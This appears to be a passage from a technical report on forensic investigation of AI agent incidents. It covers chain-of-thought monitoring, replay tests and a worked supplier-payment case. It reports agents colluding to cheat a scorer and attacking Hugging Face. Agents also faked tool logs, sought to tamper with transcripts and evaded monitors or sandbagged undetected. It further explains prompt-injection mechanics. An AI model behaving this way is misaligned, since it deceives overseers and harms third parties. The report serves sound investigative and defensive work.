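| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

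The gap in the second row probably arises because a model can mention a hint without reporting that it followed it. For example, it may write that a professor favours B, write that it will work the problem out itself, and then answer B. A document's name in an agent's reasoning is therefore evidence that the document was in the model's context, but it doesn't by itself show that the document influenced the action.

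The first row shows that the models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that appealed to their own past answer. This matters for agents because they constantly reread their own earlier output. An agent that deletes an account because its earlier summary called the account "inactive" may be similarly unlikely to mention the summary. The measured acknowledgment rate may be too low, though. Young compared one run with the hint to one without it, and a model can change its answer for unrelated reasons and land on the hinted option by chance. These chance matches make up a larger share of the cases when a hint has little effect, and this hint produced only 650 cases.

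Models also seem to mention some influences much more often than others. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents behave the same way, their reasoning will mention a suspicious email more often than an ordinary file that gave them the right answer.

The final answer reveals even less. In a rougher comparison based on keywords, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer about 28.6%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. The prompt asked the models to select one option, so short answers with no explanation are to be expected. But an investigator who has only the final answer may have no evidence to read. A company should store the reasoning if its provider supplies it. Some providers return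 only a summary of the reasoning, which needs the same caution as any other summary.

These tests used multiple-choice questions and no tools, and nobody checked the judge's decisions in Young's study. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent's reasoning would reveal the cause of a payment, but they show that a model can follow a cue without ever acknowledging it.

### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

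Newer models may reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that monitorability, or how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought, is lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Astra controls its reasoning text better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as calling the decrease "substantial".

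When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. Earlier OpenAI research had found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, which the company saw as reassuring for monitoring.

OpenAI notes that its evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors. It also reports that it found no sign of Astra hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI was testing its own product, though a company has little reason to exaggerate this particular weakness.

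The change mostly affects how much an investigator can infer from a chain of thought that contains nothing incriminating. If a model rarely includes incriminating information in its reasoning, leaving it out is only weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

### Why reasoning is still useful evidence

Some researchers reply that a model's reasoning doesn't have to describe all of its computation to be useful. Young attributes this argument to Baker and colleagues, who hold that a chain of thought can still help with monitoring if it correlates with the behaviour that matters. According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper whose co-authors included several OpenAI researchers called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. OpenAI has also credited such monitoring with helping it reduce misbehaviour in its models.

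A rough calculation supports both sides. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a memory entry influenced a deletion. Suppose also that the model would name the entry as a reason in 10% of runs even if the entry had no influence. The table shows how the investigator's estimate should change, using two rates from the hint tests for how often a model acknowledges a real influence.

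| Model acknowledges a real influence | Probability of influence if the reasoning names the entry | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 88% | 25% |
| 25% of the time | 71% | 45% |

The less forthcoming model's silence barely moves the estimate from 50%, but a mention is still useful evidence. The 10% figure is invented, and mentions would be much weaker evidence if the model routinely listed everything it had read.

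The agent's reasoning also gives the investigator things to check. If the agent wrote "the refund dispute looks old", the investigator can look for a date in the context, find out whether the agent opened the dispute file, and design a rerun around that line. Explanations the agent gives afterward are weaker evidence, because its context may have changed and a question such as "Why did you ignore the dispute?" suggests an answer.

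### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators used chains of thought on a very large scale to work out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents were working on a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and began looking for ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

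METR's main sources were a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. To check the transcripts for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that agents in the transcripts had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Most transcripts were missing a small part of what the agent had done.

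#### What METR concluded about motive

In July, The Decoder reported OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. But METR concluded in August that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", and that stealing answers seemed less important.

The evidence for this includes both what the agents wrote and what they did:

- Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving their tasks, so stolen answers would have added little.
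- They believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way.
- Before the attack, most of the activity on the board concerned ways to make a forbidden solution look legitimate.
- During the attack, a leading agent told others to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test. It seemed to lose interest when they found none.

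The last point is weaker than it looks. METR notes that this agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so the agent may have run out of budget. The attack as a whole also slowed at about the time many runs stopped together, for reasons METR doesn't know.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test never checked transcripts, and an agent could have passed just by submitting the answer it had worked out. The agents' reasoning is therefore good evidence of what they were trying to do, but an investigator who took their description of the scorer as fact would have misunderstood how the test worked.

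Motive here means the aim the agents pursued. METR didn't investigate how training had produced the agents' behaviour, which was outside the agreed scope. The investigators also separated the agents' stated attitudes from their actions. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they expected it to help the group.

#### Reasoning that contradicted the record

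In this case, the agent's reasoning was sometimes more accurate than the tool log. In the faked tool calls mentioned earlier, the recorded command wasn't the one that had run. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent's reasoning expressed pleasure that the fake had worked. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out having missed better ones.

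The agents tried to falsify their recorded actions but seemed unconcerned about hiding their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR suspects this may reflect OpenAI's practice of avoiding training on chains of thought, which could leave models with little reason to hide anything there. About 95% of the attackers were instances of an internal research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. An investigation of agents built on Astra might find less evidence in their reasoning.

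The names on the message board caused a binding problem much like the one in the banking study. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only later that it was part of an agent's name. They were also unsure whether each name always referred to the same agent, and one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. With the fuller set of transcripts, METR could trace almost any message to the run that wrote it.

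#### How firm the conclusions are

METR calls its answers preliminary and is less confident in them than it would be for a simpler incident. Its main reservation is that people read only a small part of the evidence. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as omitting a large amount of data from an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts.

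The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it replied that the first analysis agent may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it misled the investigators on purpose.

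The estimates also depended on the criteria used. METR reports that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

Outsiders can check only part of this. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited METR to 30 unedited excerpts of reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR paraphrased others and says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. OpenAI's own technical report on the incident drew partly on METR's work, and METR neither saw that report before publication nor set out to verify it, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

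METR also had no access to the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The investigators could read what its agents had written about the scorer, but they couldn't rerun the model with accurate information about the scoring to see whether the agents still attacked Hugging Face.

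## Whether a source passage caused the action

If the model that took an action is still available, an investigator can rerun a recorded step with one passage changed and see whether the action becomes more or less common. METR couldn't do this because the model was no longer available to it.

### Causal reliance

An action relies causally on a passage if changing the passage changes how likely the action is. The size of the effect is the difference between two probabilities:

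$$\Delta = P(\text{action} \mid C) - P(\text{action} \mid C')$$

Here $C$ is the delivered context, and $C'$ is the same context with the passage removed or altered.

A passage can support a value without having caused the agent to use it. Suppose an agent pays a supplier whose account number appears in an invoice, an email and a memory entry. All three support the number, but the model may have used any of them, or none if it learned the number in training.

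A passage can also cause an action without supporting any claim about that action. Suppose the agent that deleted account 4471 had a memory entry in its context that read "Closed accounts are safe to delete". The entry could have made the deletion much more likely, but a search for the source of a claim about account 4471 would miss it because it doesn't mention that account.

### Replaying the step

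To test the memory entry, the investigator:

1. restores the recorded step, with the complete request, the exact model version and the original settings, and sets the program to catch tool calls instead of running them;
2. decides what counts as the harmful action, such as any deletion call that names 4471;
3. runs the unchanged step many times to get a baseline rate;
4. removes the memory entry, leaves everything else alone, and runs the step the same number of times;
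5. compares the two counts.

The result also depends on where the replay starts. If the agent read the entry at step 2 and wrote "4471 can go" in its notes at step 5, an investigator who removes the entry from the context at step 9 leaves the notes in place. The deletion rate may not change, even though the entry led to the deletion through the notes. To measure the entry's whole effect, the investigator has to restart at step 2 without the entry and let the agent write new notes.

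### What the counts can show

Suppose the agent deletes the account in 12 of 20 runs with the entry and in 3 of 20 without it. If the entry made no difference, the 15 deletions would be scattered at random over the 40 runs, and the chance that exactly $k$ of them fell in the first group would be

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{20}{15-k}}{\binom{40}{15}}$$

Fisher's exact test adds up the chances of every split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. The total is about 0.008, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

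The size of the effect is less certain. The observed difference is 45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 66. If the observed rates were exact, at least three-quarters of the deletions with the entry present (45 out of 60) would not have happened without it. The investigator can't tell whether the deletion in the original run was one of these.

A count of zero also leaves room for doubt. If the agent had made no deletions in 20 runs without the entry, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, using a one-sided 95% bound:

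$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

Testing the cause of a rare action takes far more runs. If the agent deletes the account in 5 of 100 runs with the entry and none of 100 without it, the p-value is about 0.06. If the action never recurs in the baseline runs, removing the entry cannot lower its rate. For this reason, the effect of removal remained unknown in the one removal test that Yun and colleagues could run, which had two runs in each condition and no incident in any of them.

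Testing many passages raises the risk of a false alarm. If ten passages have no effect and the threshold is 0.05, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to matter. A common correction lowers the threshold to 0.005 for ten tests, and the result of 0.008 would no longer be significant. An investigator who identifies a passage this way should repeat the test on it with fresh runs.

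### What can weaken a replay

Yun and colleagues note that a hosted model may give different outputs for the same input, even with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed (the number that starts the random choices). One rerun therefore can't show whether a passage caused the action. The service can also change during a test, so an investigator who runs all the baseline steps on Monday and all the altered ones on Tuesday could mistake that change for an effect of the passage. Alternating the two versions avoids this.

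A retired model is harder to investigate because the replay has to use another model, which may act differently on the same text. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) had two small open-weight models regenerate the agent's side of recorded conversations, with the user's messages and the tool results copied from the record. With up to eight attempts at each tool call, the models reproduced only 44% to 51% of the calls. A larger substitute might do better, but a replay on any substitute can show only that the passage can mislead a model, not that it misled the one that caused the harm.

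Live tools create a similar gap. The program can return recorded results as long as the agent makes the recorded calls, but it has no recorded result for a different call. If the investigator stops there, the test covers only the next action. To continue the run, the investigator needs a copy of the outside system as it was at that point. Even for coding tasks inside sealed software containers, Shen, Tang and colleagues could rebuild only 70 of 94 recorded runs exactly (*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, 2026). The others printed values that changed every time. Conclusions from the runs that could be rebuilt may not hold for the rest.

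Removing text can also make the context unnatural. It may leave "see the note below" with no note, or a tool call with no result, and the model may react to that gap. The investigator can check for this by rewording the passage without changing its meaning. If rewording reduces deletions as much as removal does, the passage's content doesn't explain the drop. Replacing "Closed accounts are safe to delete" with "Never delete closed accounts" is a poor alternative, because the new sentence could prevent deletions even if the old one had no effect.

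### Passages that mask each other

Suppose the deletion tool's description says "removes inactive accounts safely", and either that description or the memory entry alone is enough to encourage the agent to delete.

| Passages in the context | Deletion rate |
|---|---|
| Both | 60% |
| Memory entry only | 60% |
| Tool description only | 60% |
| Neither | 10% |

Removing either passage alone changes nothing, and an investigator who tests them one at a time will clear both. The joint effect appears only when all four versions are compared:

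$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{entry}) - v(\text{description}) + v(\text{neither}) = 60 - 60 - 60 + 10 = -50$$

In this formula, $v$ is the deletion rate. A negative result means the passages can substitute for each other. A positive result would mean their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from an airline baggage task. The user had authorised two bags, but an outdated preference in the context said four. Qwen3-4B chose two when given the full context. It chose four when the researchers removed the user's authorisation, and two again when they also removed the outdated preference. Removing only the preference would have appeared to make no difference.

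They repeated this comparison 12,120 times on four models. In 2.4% of cases they found the same pattern, in which the model made an error only when the valid evidence was missing and the unauthorised material remained. These were constructed tasks full of conflicting material, so the rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use. Removing the user's authorisation from a prompt may also leave it without a right answer, so that the model has to guess.

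Liao and colleagues could score every combination because each task had eight removable pieces, which makes 256 versions. A task with 30 removable passages would have more than a billion.

### ContextCite: random removals and a linear model

*ContextCite* (2024) offers a way to avoid testing every combination. It starts from the probability that the model gives to the response it actually produced, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. It then removes random sets of passages, recalculates this probability for each shortened context, and fits a simple equation to the results:

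$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx w_0 + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_nv_n$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the original response, and $v_i$ is 1 if passage $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight $w_i$ is the passage's score. A large positive weight means the response becomes less likely when the passage is missing. The fitting method penalises non-zero weights, so most passages get a score of exactly zero.

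Random removals help when two passages mask each other, because some of the shortened contexts lack both. In the example above, a linear fit without a penalty to the four deletion rates would give each passage a weight of 25 points, whereas single removals gave zero. But the linear model can't show that one passage alone would have been enough.

Tang and colleagues tested the method with 64 random removals, each removing about half the sentences. They blocked the model's attention to the removed sentences instead of deleting them, so that the rest of the prompt stayed in place. In one of their collections, the median conversation had 77 sentences, and therefore more weights to estimate than measurements. The penalty makes a solution possible, but it relies on the assumption that few sentences matter. If many do, the scores will leave some of them out.

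The investigator also has to choose which part of the response to score. Removing a source passage may make the model's exact wording less likely without making the deletion less likely. Scoring only the tool's name and the argument 4471 reduces this problem. The method also needs token probabilities, which some hosted services don't return, whereas a replay needs only the model's output.

### Tokengeist: tracing an action across turns

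During a long run, the passage that most directly influenced an action is often one the agent wrote. If the agent deleted 4471 because its summary said "inactive", a method that scores the context only once may correctly identify the summary but never reach the accounts file.

Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse. In one of their airline conversations, an agent told a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". A single pass gave the highest score to the preceding tool result, which confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance. But the claim rested on an earlier message in which the agent had decided that the customer was eligible. The agent had based that decision on the customer's health reason and an insurance field in a booking record, which it had found using the customer's ID.

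Their system, Tokengeist, builds a provenance graph by working backwards from the claim:

1. It scores every earlier sentence for its influence on the claim, gives each turn the score of its strongest sentence, and keeps up to three turns.
2. If a turn came from the user or the system prompt, the trace stops there.
3. If a turn is a tool result, the trace goes to the call that requested it, because the model didn't write the result.
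4. If the model wrote the turn, Tokengeist repeats the scoring with that turn as the text to explain.

The process continues for up to eight links. The system then drops any link whose score is below 85% of that of the strongest link from the same turn.

To test it, Tang and colleagues collected 3,970 claims from 685 conversations in two existing benchmarks, ConFETTI and TauBench. Each claim has a reference graph of the turns it depends on. In TauBench, the longest path from a claim to a source averages 6.9 links. The scores come from ContextCite or from the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. The table gives averages over four small open-weight models.

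| Scoring method and benchmark | Links, one pass (F1) | Links, Tokengeist (F1) | Original sources found, one pass | Original sources found, Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, ConFETTI | 0.38 | 0.70 | 34% | 92% |
| Attention, TauBench | 0.19 | 0.53 | 15% | 87% |
| ContextCite, ConFETTI | 0.38 | 0.66 | 39% | 84% |
| ContextCite, TauBench | 0.17 | 0.49 | 24% | 78% |

Working backwards in stages helped with every scoring method, even plain similarity matching, which found most of the original sources but did poorly at identifying the links between them. Attention was also much faster than ContextCite, taking about a second to fully trace a TauBench claim, compared with 70 seconds for ContextCite.

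The collection includes 108 claims marked as hallucinations, and Tang and colleagues describe three patterns. A model may distort a value from a field or tool result, follow an earlier state of the task after someone has corrected it, or invent a claim without support. Only the first two, which this report calls distorting transformations, have a source to trace.

For hallucinated claims, the F1 for finding the text behind the error was 0.16 with one pass of attention and 0.66 with Tokengeist. The F1 for finding the evidence that would have corrected the error was only 0.28. In one conversation, a user asked the agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then said to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancelled the flight, and the correct trace for its report leads to the original request, not to the later correction it failed to follow. An investigator therefore still needs a list of material facts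 to find that omission.

A trace doesn't prove causal reliance, because a high attention weight shows where the model drew information from, but not that the action would have changed without it. The small models were also usually reading conversations another system had produced. Scores were at least as good when each model traced its own text, though mostly on shorter chains. Another weakness is that language models drew the reference graphs. The three authors reviewed 100 graphs from an early version and accepted 95, but they say agreement with the final graphs doesn't measure agreement with the model's internal causes. Traces are best used to choose which passages to replay.

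### Finding the decisive step

Sometimes the investigator has no suspect passage yet and wants to know where the run went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that decides to grant a refund, issues it, and then writes a polite confirmation. The refund call only carries out the decision from the step before, so the paper proposes changing each step and seeing whether the outcome changes.

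Most methods instead have a language model read the trace and name the decisive step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines that step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. It links each step to the earlier content it used, picks out suspicious steps, and follows their effects towards the result. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings at step 16, and gave a wrong count at step 19. DeFA named step 16, which matched the human label.

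*FALAT* (2026) also follows dependencies between steps. The table shows how often several methods identified the exact labelled step. Who&When and Who&When Pro are collections of failed runs.

| Method | Failed runs | Exact step named |
|---|---|---|
| Best result quoted in *Causal Agent Replay* | Who&When | about 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | Algorithm-generated systems | 38.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | Hand-crafted systems | 18.9% |
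| *FALAT* | Algorithm-generated systems | 46.0% |
| *FALAT* | Hand-crafted systems | 29.1% |
| GLM-5.2 reading the whole run at once | Who&When | 17.9% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 52.7% |
| GLM-5.2 reading the whole run at once | Who&When Pro, text only | 69.7% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, text only | 80.3% |

DeFA's score of 80.3% may overstate how reliable it would be in an investigation, since the simplest method scored almost 70% on the same runs. Who&When Pro contains deliberately inserted errors, which seem to be much easier to find than the errors in Who&When. An investigator's case is more like those in Who&When, where the best method in the table was wrong nearly half the time.

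#### Testing the labels by replay

Shen and colleagues questioned whether the labelled steps cause failures. They restarted failed coding runs from many points and measured the agent's chance of success from each. If the chance falls sharply between two steps, the run went wrong there. Each run took about 331 restarts. An investigator could use the same method but count harmful actions instead of successes.

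In one run, the agent's chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, when a file search led it to the wrong part of the code. Nothing had visibly failed yet. Across 47 failed runs, the largest drop typically came a little over a quarter of the way through.

Four language-model judges gave 188 answers about where these runs had gone wrong, and only seven named the step where the chance of success fell most. At 107 of the 162 steps they labelled (66%), it didn't fall at all. It also didn't fall at five of the ten steps tested from a human annotator's labels. The two newest judges reported a mistake in eight of ten runs that had succeeded.

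The two methods measure different things, so these results don't prove that the labels were wrong under Deng and colleagues' definition. Suppose an agent misreads the refund note nine times in ten, and deletes the account whenever it misreads the note but never otherwise. Before it reads the note, its chance of keeping the account is only 10%, so the misreading lowers that chance by just 10 percentage points. Correcting the misreading would raise it to 100%. A restart shows whether the agent did worse than usual at a step, while replacing the step with a correct one shows whether the mistake mattered. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses replacement. It changes one step, reruns what follows and checks whether the failure becomes a success.

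Often no single step is responsible. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined gradually. In simulations based on the measured curves, even the full restart procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time, so an investigator may do better to report a range of steps. The study covers two related models doing coding tasks, so the proportions could differ for agents that handle payments or records.

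The other obstacle is the amount of compute that replay takes. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) trains a small predictor on earlier replay results so that it can rank the events in a new trace without running the model. The ranking shows which events to replay first, but it isn't a substitute for replaying them.

### Prompt injection or honest misreading

In a prompt injection, text that the agent reads as data acts as an instruction. Someone who can edit a document, email or web page that the agent reads can therefore redirect it, even if they have no access to the company's systems. In an honest misreading, the text contains only ordinary content, and the model misinterprets it.

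To tell the two cases apart, the investigator needs to remove the instruction and leave the facts in place, because removing the whole document may make the harmful action disappear in both. *AgentSentry* (2026) adds a useful control by also varying the user's request. It replays the step with either the original request or a fixed neutral text, and with either the original tool result or a cleaned version, then counts how often the same action appears. The counts below are invented, for two examples in which the agent read a bill and sent money to the wrong account.

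| User's request | Bill | Wrong transfers in 20 runs: injected instruction | Wrong transfers in 20 runs: misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 14 | 14 |
| Masked | Original | 13 | 0 |
| Original | Cleaned | 0 | 14 |
| Masked | Cleaned | 0 | 0 |

An agent following an injected instruction sends the money even when the user hasn't asked it to pay anything, and stops once the instruction is removed. If a misreading caused the payment, there is no instruction to remove, and the agent has no reason to pay anyone unless the user asks.

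Real cases can fall between these patterns. An injected instruction may work only alongside a related request, so a count of zero with the request masked doesn't rule out an attack. An attacker may also give no instruction and instead replace the account number on a real bill. The agent would then faithfully copy the wrong number, as it would if a clerk had mistyped it.

A source marked as untrusted can still be the cause of an action. Liao and colleagues added a claim to an otherwise unchanged context and varied only whether a label called its source trusted or untrusted. Changing the label changed the action in 5.4% of cases when the claim competed with the correct action, and in 1.7% when the claim supported it. Most of these changes were improvements. But the five models still made errors in 9.5% of cases when a competing claim was marked untrusted, compared with 6.7% when no claim was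 added. Without an explicit rule about which sources to follow, the error rate with the untrusted claim was 14.9%. The label was only a line of text in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how models treat sources that arrive through separate channels.

A replay can show that an instruction in a document caused a transfer, but it can't show why the instruction was there. A manager's note to staff, "clear all closed accounts today", could have the same effect on an agent as an attacker's text. To call the incident an attack, the investigator needs evidence from outside the model: who wrote the passage, when it entered the document, whether it had any business purpose, and who gained from the action. The agent's own source list is weak evidence on this point, as the four attack cases in the banking study showed. A finding based on the counts above might read:

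> The agent made the transfer in 14 of 20 runs with the original bill, and in none of 20 when the bill lacked one sentence telling the reader to send money to this account. With the user's request masked, it still made the transfer in 13 of 20 runs. The transfer therefore depended causally on an instruction in the bill. The bill's edit history is missing, so it is unclear who added the sentence and whether they meant to mislead the agent.

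## A worked investigation from payment to finding

The following case is constructed, and its test results are invented. A company uses two agents to pay its suppliers. A summarising agent reads the documents about an invoice and writes a short summary, and a payment agent reads the summary and makes the payment. On 20 May they process an invoice for £48,000, dated 2 May. The summarising agent reads a contract and an email from the supplier:

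> Contract: Invoices are payable within 45 days. Payments above £25,000 need written approval from the finance director. Pay to account 40718265.

> Email, 14 May: We may change accounts next quarter. The new number would be 60183352. Please do not use it until we have confirmed it by phone.

It writes:

> Payment is due within 45 days. The supplier has moved to a new account. Approval is on file.

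A script attaches the account numbers that appear in the two documents, and the payment agent sends £48,000 to 60183352. On 22 June the supplier asks why the invoice is still unpaid. It had mistyped its new account number, which should have ended in 25, and nobody had confirmed it by phone, so the money is in a stranger's account.

### Freezing the records

The company suspends the payment agent's credentials, asks the bank to recall the money, and copies the records before anyone corrects anything. The blogger at tianpan.co recommends copying them within fifteen minutes of declaring an incident. The payment was made 33 days ago, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. A company that relied on its provider's copy under such a policy would have lost the record of the summarising step three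 days before the supplier complained.

Besides the minimum record for both agents, the investigator needs the script and its output, the email with its headers, the payment tool's log and the bank's confirmation. The investigator also needs the payment agent's permissions as they stood on 20 May, which are easy to forget. Someone will probably tighten them within hours of the complaint, and without a copy nobody can show what the agent was able to do that day.

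Material from outside the company may be harder to preserve. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that a web page that diverted an agent may have changed or disappeared by the time of the investigation. Here the investigator can ask the supplier for its copy of the email, which will also help show whether the email is genuine.

### The payment and its arguments

The bank's log confirms the transfer. The payment agent's raw output contains this call, and the program passed it on unchanged:

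```
pay(invoice="INV-2093", amount=48000, account="60183352", approved=true)
```

The investigator traces each argument back through the payment agent's context and then to the documents behind it.

| Argument | Source in the payment agent's context | Where that came from |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number and amount | The invoice | The supplier |
| Account 60183352 | The script's list, where it has the label "email" | The supplier's email |
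| `approved=true` | "Approval is on file" in the summary | Nothing found so far |

The account number is an accurate copy of a wrong source, but that doesn't explain why the agent chose it over the contract's number, which was also on the list. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Analysis checklists* (2020), written for its investigators, recommend marking decision points like this one, where other options were available, on the timeline. The only text in the payment agent's context that favours the new account over the old one is "The supplier has moved to a new account".

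### What each agent received

The summarising agent's logged request contains the contract and the email in full, and the request's length matches the provider's token count. The agent had no memory entries. Its system prompt includes the instruction "Write at most three short sentences."

The payment agent received the invoice, the summary, the script's list and the tool definition. Its system prompt told it to set `approved` to true for payments above £25,000 only if approval was on file. It never received the contract or the email, so it can't have ignored the supplier's warning.

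Another question in the ATSB's checklists is why an action made sense to the person at the time. For an agent, the investigator can ask whether the action followed from the context delivered to it. Here it did, because the summary contained both a new account and an approval, so the investigator looks for the errors in the summarising step.

### Matching the summary with its sources

The investigator first checks each claim in the summary against the contract and the email. A colleague who hasn't seen the summary lists the facts in those documents that could affect the payment, and the investigator looks for each one in the summary.

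| Source text | Summary | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| "Invoices are payable within 45 days" | "Payment is due within 45 days" | Faithful transformation |
| "We may change accounts next quarter" | "The supplier has moved to a new account" | Distorting transformation |
| No passage about approval of this invoice | "Approval is on file" | Fabrication |
| "Please do not use it until we have confirmed it by phone" | Absent | Suppression |

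The fabrication label is the most debatable of these. The contract requires approval, and the model may have turned that requirement into a report that someone had met it. In the deletion case, the claim of consent counted as a distortion because an error message read "customer consent required". But that message was a reply about one particular deletion. The contract clause is a standing rule that predates the invoice, so it doesn't concern whether anyone approved this payment. Another investigator could reasonably classify the claim as a distortion, so the finding should quote the clause, though the repair is the same under either label.

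The summary also leaves out the £25,000 rule. This isn't suppression, because the payment agent had the same rule in its own instructions and a reminder would probably have changed nothing.

### Testing the causes

The investigator reruns the payment agent's step with the payment tool disconnected, changing one part of the summary at a time.

| Summary given to the payment agent | Payments to the new account |
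|---|---|
| As written | 20 of 20 |
| "Has moved" corrected to "may move next quarter" | 3 of 20 |
| Phone condition added | 4 of 20 |
| "Approval is on file" removed | 1 of 20 |

Correcting any one of these three errors would probably have prevented the payment. All three therefore contributed, and the test gives no reason to call one of them the real cause.

The investigator then reruns the summarising step to find out why the phone condition disappeared. The agent omits the condition in 16 of 20 runs with the three-sentence limit and in 4 of 20 without it. The limit probably contributed to the omission, and whoever wrote it presumably wanted the summaries to be readable.

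Ezell and colleagues sort such causes into three groups. The sentence limit is a system factor, a design choice that stays the same from run to run. The mistyped email is a contextual factor because it is specific to this task. The errors in the summary are what they call cognitive errors, meaning observable flaws. The term doesn't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

They divide cognitive errors further, into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. These categories are harder to apply here because the output looks the same whether the model missed the phone condition or noticed it and treated it as unimportant. The finding of suppression avoids this problem because it requires only the two texts.

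### The permission to pay

The payment tool accepted `approved=true` from the agent without verifying it, and the agent's credentials allowed it to pay any amount to any account. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access as a factor separate from the agent's errors.

It is worth reporting separately because it is a setting in another system, so the investigator can't find it by comparing an output with its sources. It also determines how much damage an error can do. If the summary on 20 May had been correct, the company would have lost nothing, but the agent could still have paid a stranger the next time a summary was wrong. If the tool had checked for the approval in the finance department's own records, it would have rejected the payment despite the wrong summary.

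The payment agent needs permission to pay, so the finding should name the specific gaps. The agent could pay more than £25,000 without an approval that the tool had checked, and it could pay an account that nobody had confirmed. The ATSB's checklists have separate questions about controls that prevent a problem and controls that detect it or limit its consequences. A check on approvals is preventive. An alert to the finance team about any first payment to a new account would be a recovery control, and might have let the bank recall the money the same day.

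The company also needs to know who granted the permission and why. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses aviation as the model because air accident investigators almost always study the organisational decisions behind a technical failure. Perhaps someone set up the agent for small invoices and nobody reviewed its limits when larger ones arrived.

### How the findings change with the facts

| What is different | "The supplier has moved" | "Approval is on file" | Missing phone condition |
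|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Distortion | Fabrication | Suppression by the model, probably because of the length limit |
| The program cut the email before delivery | Fabrication, unless part of the email survived | Fabrication | Suppression, with the condition lost before delivery |
| A memory note already said approval was on file | Distortion | Faithful copy of the note | No change |
| The company didn't keep the system prompt | Conflicts with the email, but another source may have supported it | Unresolved | Suppression, cause unresolved |
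| The email was forged | Distortion | Fabrication | No change |

If the program had cut the email, the model couldn't have distorted it. But a model is unlikely to invent a change of account just when a real email mentions one, so the investigator should look for a fragment that survived the cut, such as a subject line reading "New account details". If there is one, the model would have distorted that fragment, and the company should change how its program trims documents.

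To explain the memory note, the investigator has to go back to the run that created it. Suppose the finance director had approved a different invoice in March, and the agent saved "approval on file for this supplier". The distortion then happened in March, when the agent recorded an approval for one invoice as an approval for the supplier. Every later run that read the note needs checking too.

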